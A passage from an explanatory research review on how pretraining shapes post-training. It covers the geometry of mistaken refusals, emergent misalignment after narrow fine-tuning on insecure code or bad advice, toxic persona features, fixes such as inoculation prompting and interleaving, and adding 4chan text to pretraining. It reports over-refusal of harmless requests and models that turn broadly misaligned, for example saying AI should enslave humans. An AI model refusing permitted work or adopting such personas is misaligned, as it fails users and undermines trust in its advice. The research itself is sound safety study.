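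Post-training changed the correlations much more in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the middle-layer correlations were about the same before and after. In Mistral-Small-24B, they differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for economic value at the layers tested. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference larger than 1 means that the sign changed.

The sign of the correlation can also change between layers. In the post-trained Qwen model, the correlation between the moral and economic measurements was 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17, although the model's moral and economic ratings were positively correlated. So we can't infer from a base model's activations at one layer that it would make the same mistakes as the post-trained model.

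### The geometry of mistaken refusals

Over-refusal has a more obvious drawback, because it makes an assistant less useful. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. They calculated a direction for correct refusals by taking the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused and subtracting the average on harmless requests that it answered. They calculated a direction for mistaken refusals the same way, but started with the average on harmless requests that the model refused.

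The direction for correct refusals was similar across tasks, and a single direction captured about 80% of the variation. The directions for mistaken refusals differed by task. Wrongly refused translation requests had activations close to those of other translation requests, not to those of harmful requests. At layer 17, the cosine between the average direction for mistaken refusals and the direction for correct ones was 0.41.

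Maskey and colleagues then tested whether both kinds of refusal depend on the same direction. They compared a correction that varied by task with removing the correct-refusal direction everywhere.

| Requests refused | No correction | One global correction | Task-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The global correction prevented more correct refusals than mistaken ones. It acts on the direction behind correct refusals and affects mistaken ones only because the two directions partly overlap. Their cosine of 0.41 makes the smallest selective update only 10% longer, so the overlap isn't the main obstacle. The task-specific correction did better on both kinds of request, but it still more than halved the correct refusals, so it wasn't very selective either.

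The main dataset had only 48 mistaken refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis, so the evidence that the directions depend on the task comes mostly from two tasks. Maskey and colleagues report a similar pattern in a wider set of tasks.

### Eleven directions with the same effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three post-trained models. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that look harmful. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for different categories mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

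Despite these differences, the directions had much the same effect when used for steering. Joad and colleagues chose test requests so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the directions tended to raise both rates. In Llama-3-8B, the direction for incomplete questions raised them to 65% and 70%, and most of the others raised both to nearly 100%. The wording of the refusals did differ: one direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

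Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared by many categories and others specific to a topic or style of refusal. They think the shared core explains why the directions have such similar effects.

But simple arithmetic predicts much the same result. Suppose a model refuses when the score $w\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold. Steering adds the same vector $\alpha r$ to the activations for every request, so the score becomes

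$$w\cdot(x+\alpha r) = w\cdot x + \alpha\,(w\cdot r).$$

The added term is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so steering along any direction where $w\cdot r$ is positive works like lowering the threshold. It can't change how requests rank by score. Real models aren't linear, but the similar trade-offs may reflect how steering works more than how the models represent refusal.

The two studies agree that mistaken refusals have their own directions, which partly overlap with those for correct refusals. For correct refusals, Maskey and colleagues found one shared direction when they varied the task, while Joad and colleagues found several when they varied the reason for refusing. These findings could both be true, because a direction could be stable across tasks but not across reasons. Joad and colleagues also found a large shared component. Removing a direction averaged over all 11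 categories prevented 70% to 87% of the refusals of harmful requests, more than removing any single category's direction did.

The two studies also differ on whether the trade-off is avoidable, but their results are compatible. Joad and colleagues tested only fixed directions, whereas the more successful correction in the other study varied with the task, and a correction that varies can change how requests rank. Neither study tested base models, so neither shows whether pretraining causes over-refusal.

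### A badly placed threshold

A model might rank requests correctly by harmfulness but refuse too readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 post-trained models under system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before a user's request. If a model refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, its sensitivity $d'$ and threshold $c$ are

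$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, as before. A lower $c$ means more refusals of both kinds.

System prompts that emphasised refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.30, and those that emphasised answering gave 0.55. Sensitivity ($d'$) changed less, from 2.25 with prompts that emphasised evidence to 2.46 with those that emphasised answering. At a $d'$ of 2.3, raising $c$ from 0.30 to 0.55 would lower the refusal rate for safe requests from about 7% to 4%, but would also lower it for harmful requests from 80% to 72%.

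Base models can show a similar shift. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that the base version of OLMo-3-7B refused both safe and unsafe requests when its reply began with words of apology.

A threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gupta and Tanwisuth found large differences in $d'$ between models, and moving a threshold doesn't change $d'$.

### Training data that is too coarse

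Over-refusal could also arise because the training data doesn't show the model which part of a harmful request makes it harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a video of fake customer testimonials. Training a model to refuse this request may also link refusal to harmless phrases in it, such as "create a video" or even "can you help me".

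In one study, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to stop refusing. After training on refusals alone, the model refused all of the harmless rewrites. When the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, it refused 71% of the rewrites but only 45% of looser paraphrases. The more a harmless request resembled the harmful training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

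Xue and colleagues next compared training on about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions with training on only 248 harmless examples based on the rewrites. The model refused 96% of school maths problems after the first and 1% after the second. A blurred representation can't easily explain this difference, since maths problems look nothing like harmful requests and the starting model was the same in both cases.

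The matched examples worked less well on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% measured before any refusal training. The model also complied with 8% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1%. Coarse data therefore seems to explain the crudest over-refusal, but may not explain all the mistakes on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

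### A blurred base representation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from plainly harmless ones in three post-trained models. The probes did this well, but they classified look-alikes from OR-Bench, which are harmless requests that resemble malicious ones, much as they classified malicious requests. This is weak evidence that the models blur the two, because the probes' training data contained no look-alikes. The probes may have learned to detect alarming words, and another direction in the models' representations may separate look-alikes from malicious requests.

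Other evidence suggests that the distinction exists but gets lost before the model answers. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the user's request, the activations for some wrongly refused requests sit among those for harmless ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat in two dimensions. Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes were separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation in other dimensions, so the overlap may be smaller than it looks.

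Base models contain a general distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes on three base models ranked a harmful request above a benign one in 91% to 94% of pairs, compared with 95% to 98% for their post-trained versions. A classifier that used only the words in the requests scored 83% to 85%, so these requests were probably easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless requests with similar wording would be.

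*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking a blur in base models to later over-refusal. It used the neural tangent kernel to estimate how much training on a toxic prompt would change a model's output on a harmless prompt that resembles it. This influence was already high in base models and stayed about the same during SFT. But the estimate used only 25 prompts of each kind. The toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes also came from the same test set, while ordinary prompts came from another, so some of the measured influence may be due to shared style.

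Their experiment gives stronger evidence. Before teaching three base models to refuse, they added a short stage that pushed the activations of 500 toxic prompts away from those of 250 look-alikes at a middle layer. For comparison, they trained other copies without this stage and added the look-alikes to the SFT data instead. The table shows the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that each model answered.

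| Base model | Ordinary SFT | Look-alikes added to SFT | Look-alikes separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Separating the prompts first reduced over-refusal in all three models, with little or no loss of safety on harmful prompts. We would expect this if the base models' representations were part of the problem. The result also resembles that of the copying experiment, in which models with more separate circuits refused more selectively.

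However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the prompts first. The extra stage updated all the weights up to the middle layer, while SFT trained only small add-on matrices. Look-alikes were also a third of the prompts in the extra stage but only about 1% of the SFT data. Since 750 prompts and less than a minute of training were enough, the base models probably already had most of what they needed to draw the distinction, even though it was hard to act on.

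### How to tell the explanations apart

The existing evidence fits a mixture of causes, in proportions that probably vary between models. To measure those proportions, researchers could first test how well several base models separate harmful requests from closely matched safe ones. They could then give every model the same post-training, varying only the number of matched safe examples, and calculate sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) from the refusals.

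If a blurred base representation is the main cause, the models that separated the requests poorly before post-training should have the lowest $d'$ after it, even with the same data. If coarse data is the main cause, $d'$ should depend mostly on the number of matched examples. If the threshold is the main cause, $d'$ should be high throughout, and the models should differ from a well-behaved assistant mainly in $c$.

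Lu, Xu and colleagues did part of this by changing the representations of base models and measuring over-refusal afterwards, but they didn't test whether base models with worse initial separation later over-refuse more. The chemistry developer could try a small version with one base model by training copies of it on 0, 250 and 1,000 safe questions that closely match the dangerous ones. If $d'$ on new questions rises quickly as the number of safe questions increases, better data may be enough. If it barely changes, the developer has more reason to suspect the base model.

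## Why does training on a narrow fault spread to other behaviour?

Over-refusal spreads between similar requests, but fine-tuning can also change how a model answers questions with no obvious similarity to the training data. Betley and colleagues found a case of this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

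Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The 20% figure comes from eight questions they selected. On 48 questions they chose in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The misalignment largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a security course. So the code alone can't explain the spread, and what it implied about whoever wrote it seems to matter.

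### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

At least two rules fit the insecure code equally well. The model could learn to be a bad adviser in general, or only when it writes code. The training data contain only code, so the outcome depends on which rule the model learns more easily during fine-tuning.

Pretraining probably favours the broad rule (behave badly everywhere) over the narrow one (behave badly only on the fine-tuned topic). Web text is full of villains, cheats and people who give terrible advice, so a single strong feature for such people helps a base model predict it. A feature for people who sabotage code but are decent about everything else would help much less. Since fine-tuning reuses strong features before it builds weak ones, it would mostly strengthen the general feature. The narrow rule also takes more computation, because it needs a shift in activations that depends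 on the topic, while the broad rule needs only the same shift towards "bad adviser" every time.

This would explain the security course result. A teacher who supplies vulnerable code on request isn't a bad adviser, so strengthening the bad-adviser feature wouldn't help the model predict the data.

There is some direct evidence that the broad rule is easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn it because the optimiser finds it more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower rule by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and behaved better elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest advantage in behaviour was about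 4 points out of 100. They varied only the schedule, though, so different training data might still lead to a narrow rule.

### Features for bad characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the general feature inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code, since training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model's list starts with freelance work, while the list from a model trained on bad car advice starts with robbing a bank.

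To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's activations. They used it to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the narrow fine-tuning. They then picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered with each one. The ten with the strongest effect on misalignment included one they call the toxic persona, which responds most in web text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

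Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. It was also an early sign of misalignment, appearing when only 5% of the training answers were bad and measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

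Reinforcement learning provides another kind of evidence. SFT might in principle teach a bad character from scratch, because thousands of bad answers contain a lot of information. A reward is only one number per answer, yet Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. This suggests that training drew on something the model already had. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

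Bad characters are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's later post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But suppressing many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment in the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the bad-character features drive it.

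### What was there before fine-tuning?

The toxic persona direction probably formed during pretraining, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features to particular kinds of text. In four open models, they found features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation that grew stronger during narrow fine-tuning. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a minority of the features they selected caused misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

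Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the effective features. They found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A model can therefore learn a feature from stories even if fine-tuning on more stories doesn't reliably activate it in the assistant. The fine-tuning text may have to resemble the assistant's own answers, or have some quality of machine-written text.

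A result from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggests that the format of the training data matters. They fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, the downvoted one more. People wrote all the answers, so the effect doesn't require machine-written text. It is more surprising that the upvoted answers also caused misalignment, since a bad-adviser feature can't easily explain that. The further training probably undid some of the models' earlier safety training. If so, the difference between the two datasets is better evidence for the persona explanation than the total effect of either.

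Nadaf ran the most direct test of whether the spread needs a representation that already exists. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones, so the model represents recklessness in code much as it does in sport.

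Nadaf then removed the shared part of these subspaces from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size did not change the rate. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Perhaps the model could learn to give bad advice only through its general representation of a reckless speaker, which would make the broad and narrow behaviour inseparable for it. Alternatively, the intervention may have been too imprecise. The subspace also came from an instruction-tuned model, so Nadaf can't tell whether it formed in pretraining. The security-course control didn't work in this model, where the educational version of the code caused slightly more misalignment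 (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%).

### Predicting where the fault will spread

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question harmfully and the next one well. If this variation depends on representations that existed before the fine-tuning, activations from before the fine-tuning should predict which questions get harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues ran each test question, without an answer, through the base model and the instruct model. They computed the squared projections of each question's activations onto 150 random directions, and fitted a sparse linear model to predict from these how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

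The table shows $R^2$ on questions left out of the fit, with predictions made from the activations at each question's last token. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average score.

| Narrow training data | Test questions | Base model's activations | Instruct model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1,414 ordinary questions | 0.41 | 0.39 |
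| Financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The base model's activations predicted the scores about as well as the instruct model's did, so most of the useful information was present before post-training. But this doesn't show that pretraining determined where the fault would spread. Some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others, and any good representation of the questions would reflect that. For example, it is easier to give dangerous advice about an investment than in a summary of a mathematical passage. A baseline that used only the questions' wording would show how much of the prediction comes from this difference.

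A second measurement, closer to the mechanism, compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for the training prompts and for the test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to rebuild the change for each test question from the 128 main directions of change for the training prompts. The rebuilt and actual changes had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. The more a test question had overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its change was to theirs. At a middle layer, this prior overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26%, and averaging over all the tokens of a prompt also weakened the relationship considerably.

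So a fault seems to spread more to behaviours whose representations overlap with its own, as one would expect from the arithmetic of overlapping directions. Vetter and colleagues cite similar work by Minegishi and colleagues, who found that training data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if the data's features lie close to toxic features.

### Changing what pretraining contained

None of these studies changed the pretraining data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied this data for a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each sequence belonged to one of ten domains, which determined what it contained, and one of twelve tasks, which determined how to answer. Every task had two valid answers, such as the first and last elements of the sequence. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and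 the other "misaligned", although neither was harmful.

The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. They then trained each model with SFT on aligned answers for every task and domain, and afterwards fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain. They measured how far the misaligned answers spread to the same task in other domains.

On the easiest task, pretraining made little difference to the spread, which stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15%. It also rose as a share of the misalignment in the trained domain, from 20% to 37%, so the model learning the fault more thoroughly in that domain doesn't fully explain the increase.

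Pretraining can therefore affect how selective later fine-tuning is, even when all the models receive the same alignment training in between. At the top of the range, though, the model's pretraining data contained no aligned answers, so fine-tuning may have restored its original behaviour (the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe) rather than taught it a fault.

In the artificial data, misalignment spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned badly, which suggests that better learning does not always help selectivity. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model does a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all of them. If so, the shared computation that lets a model apply a skill to new topics would also spread a fault to them.

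Real language models showed a similar pattern. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful answers in one of twelve combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. If the chemistry developer accidentally trained a model on careless advice about storing chemicals, the model would be more likely to give careless advice about medicines than to write bad summaries of chemistry papers.

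### Learning from characters in stories

If fine-tuning works by strengthening a character, the assistant might pick up a fault from a character who isn't an assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping other people. In 100 of the stories, the helper reacted to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on other subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

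The fault spread from fictional people to an AI assistant, but it still depended on the insult. So a fault can spread in one respect and stay narrow in another. The 5,900 harmless stories probably helped keep it narrow, because they showed polite exchanges with good advice, which ruled out the idea that helpers are always harmful.

The assistant learned more from some characters than from others. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training on both kinds of character, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more. The researchers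 call this the affinity effect, and they largely reproduced it in a base model prompted to play each kind of character.

The model had therefore learned both habits in training and associated each with a type of person. To do this, it had to represent the difference between helpful and dismissive people, which the base model evidently already did. It did not separate helpful people from a helpful AI in the same way. *Story Imprinting* suggests that this result may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained no AI characters. The conflict seems mild, since Marks and colleagues' Assistant direction already seems to represent helpful, professional people in base models.

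The affinity effect can also reveal similarities that nobody would think to probe for. When two sets of characters differed only in the university on their mugs and sweatshirts, GPT-4.1 copied the habits of characters from elite universities 50% of the time and those of the other characters 22% of the time.

### Explaining a fault away

Changes to post-training can often narrow the spread, so the base model's features don't fully determine it. The simplest method is to give the model another explanation for the bad answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets when the instruction was removed at test time. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The security-course control may work similarly, since its prompt also gives the reason for the bad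 code.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place this method in a general theory. If training maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_0$, the best possible model gives the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

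Suppose that the preferred replies are more helpful than the rejected ones but also happen to be more flattering. The reward then contains a term for flattery, and training will raise flattery along with helpfulness. Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to "explain away" the unwanted term:

- *Inoculation prompting* asks for flattery during training, so that $\pi_0$ already predicts it and the model has little left to learn about it.
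- *Activation steering* does the same by adding a flattery direction to the activations during training.
- *Reward shaping* replaces the reward with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is a flattery score, for example from a probe, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction.
- *Data filtering* removes the words or examples in which flattery predicts the preference.

To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the SFT and DPO data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it one of five unwanted traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, though filtering individual words worked less well for traits that run through a whole reply. A deliberately added trait is easier to remove because the researcher knows what to look for. But they also used sparse autoencoders to predict what an ordinary preference dataset would teach.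 Across groups of features, their main method's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's replies changed after DPO.

The methods still depend on what the model represents. An inoculation prompt, for instance, works only if the model represents what the prompt describes. A developer could use these methods to separate helpfulness from flattery because the model already distinguishes the two, but they are less useful for a distinction that the model can't make.

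### Does adding good examples make the training narrower?

A developer could also mix in good answers on other subjects, called interleaving, because the broad rule doesn't fit those answers. In one set of runs in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), misalignment was about 30% when safe examples made up 1% of the data, 3% when they made up 5%, and 1% when they made up 20%. In another set, it was still 11% with 5% safe examples.

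Fine-tuning on good examples can also repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the broad misalignment. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead left only 0.5% misalignment, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The health advice therefore removed the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the original fault.

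Later work suggests that such repairs may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The models gave misaligned answers to questions involving fish or the sea, but not to general questions. *ContextLift* (2026) found the same problem after training on bad professional advice. Interleaving general safety data reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%, but adding one sentence that mentioned the trained domain raised it to 19% for security, 42% for law and 58% for medicine. Repeating the same safety examples didn't help.

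This result is bad for safety because an ordinary test would miss the fault. It is more mixed as evidence about selectivity. The good examples taught the models to limit the fault to certain contexts, so the models could represent and use a narrower rule. But they learned to misbehave whenever the topic comes up, which is broader than giving bad answers to requests for professional advice. The good examples ruled out misbehaving in every context but didn't show the models where the boundary should be.

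Researchers also disagree about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment even on ordinary questions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* tested Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and traced much of the disagreement to the test questions. Lengthening the short standard questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data if their test questions differed in length.

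The study also found a region of the model's activations that predicted which benign examples would reduce misalignment. Rewriting benign data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. This fits the finding that changes spread between prompts with overlapping representations, and it gives the chemistry developer a way to choose examples before training. The developer would still need to test the trained model with both long and short prompts, and with questions that mention chemistry in passing.

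## Should a model see harmful text in pretraining in order to recognise it?

Emergent misalignment seems to draw on the villains and bad advisers in a model's pretraining text, so a developer might want to leave such text out. Some developers already filter for harm. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexually explicit content and sensitive personal information from Beam's pretraining data, then training the model separately on safety.

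A model can't easily repeat what it never learned, but filtering harmful text out of pretraining data may also remove the examples that teach it to tell harmful text from harmless text. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of filtering out toxic text in 2023. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the filtered models were worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. If post-training mostly reuses distinctions learned in pretraining, a filtered model could behave better before post-training but be harder to improve during it.

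### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues argue that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They reason that, because of superposition, a model may represent a feature that is rare in the training data along a direction that overlaps heavily with those of more common features. Suppressing the rare feature will then damage the others.

Li and colleagues first tested this on tiny transformers. The training data came from three Markov chains, which are random processes that step between states. The chains shared the same four states but followed different rules. Each chain had four distinct sequences, and they counted each sequence as a feature, so the models had to fit 12 features into a residual stream with only 4 dimensions.

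The Welch bound shows how much overlap this forces. Take $N$ directions of length 1 in $M$ dimensions and put all $N^2$ of their dot products in a matrix. The matrix has at most $M$ non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to $N$, so the squares of its entries add up to at least $N^2/M$. Each direction's product with itself is 1, which accounts for $N$ of that total. The other $N(N-1)$ entries share the rest, so their average square is at least

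$$\frac{N^2/M - N}{N(N-1)} = \frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}.$$

The largest absolute cosine can't be smaller than the square root of this average. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the squares add up to at least 144/4 = 36. Subtracting 12 leaves 24 to share among 132 entries, or 0.18 each, and the square root is 0.43. (Reaching 0.43 would require every pair to overlap equally, which is impossible for 12 directions in four dimensions, but an arrangement with a maximum of 0.5 does exist.)

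The trained models packed their features much less efficiently than this, with an average entanglement of around 0.8. Li and colleagues then gave one chain less data than the other two and trained ten models on each mixture. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest when its data were scarcest. As the chain's share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, but not below it.

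By analogy, a model that has read little toxic text might represent toxicity along a direction that it mostly uses for something else. The analogy is loose because a feature in the toy model is a single sequence, whereas toxicity is a property that many texts share.

### Adding 4chan to the pretraining data

Li and colleagues next trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on mixtures of text from C4 and 4chan. C4 is a collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic and low-quality text, and 4chan is an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 text constant. They trained two models on each mixture.

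Adding 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% when it made up a fifth of the data and 31.4% when it made up a quarter. Models trained on more 4chan text were also more accurate when asked whether a text was toxic.

Probes for toxicity were also slightly more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference across attention heads was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. This interval seems to reflect variation between heads rather than between training runs, so it doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if someone trained the models again. The number of heads with unusually high accuracy also grew, which matters more because steering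 acts only on the most accurate heads. Li and colleagues also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about 6 for the clean model and 11 for the other.

### Which model is easier to detoxify?

The main experiment compared methods of making the models less toxic. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which concerns demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The last two columns below give prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a method damages the model.

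| Treatment | Toxigen, clean model | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity, clean model | Real Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
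| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model.

The steering results look better than they are, because the same strength of steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like going from choosing among 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among 25. It is fairer to compare medium steering of this model with strong steering of the clean one, since their losses are nearly equal. The 4chan model still does much better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering gives it a clearer advantage on both sets.

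The DPO results are stronger evidence for developers, who rely on post-training more than on steering. DPO greatly reduced the 4chan model's toxicity but barely affected the clean model's, at almost the same loss. With SFT, the benefit was only about two points.

Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. After SFT and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 15% on Toxigen and at 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts. The differences between 10% and 15% were under a point, and each mixture had only two training runs, so either share could be the best.

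Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts automatically optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance. Without steering, it worked on at least 80% of prompts for both models.

### Would this hold for a larger model?

Olmo-1B was trained on at most 26 billion tokens in these runs, a tiny amount by current standards. A larger model's trillions of training tokens will include many insults even if a filter removes most of them, so the model may already represent toxicity well enough that more examples add little. C4 and 4chan are also extremes, and they differ in more than toxicity. A control model trained on an equally informal but friendly forum would show how much of the benefit came from the toxic content.

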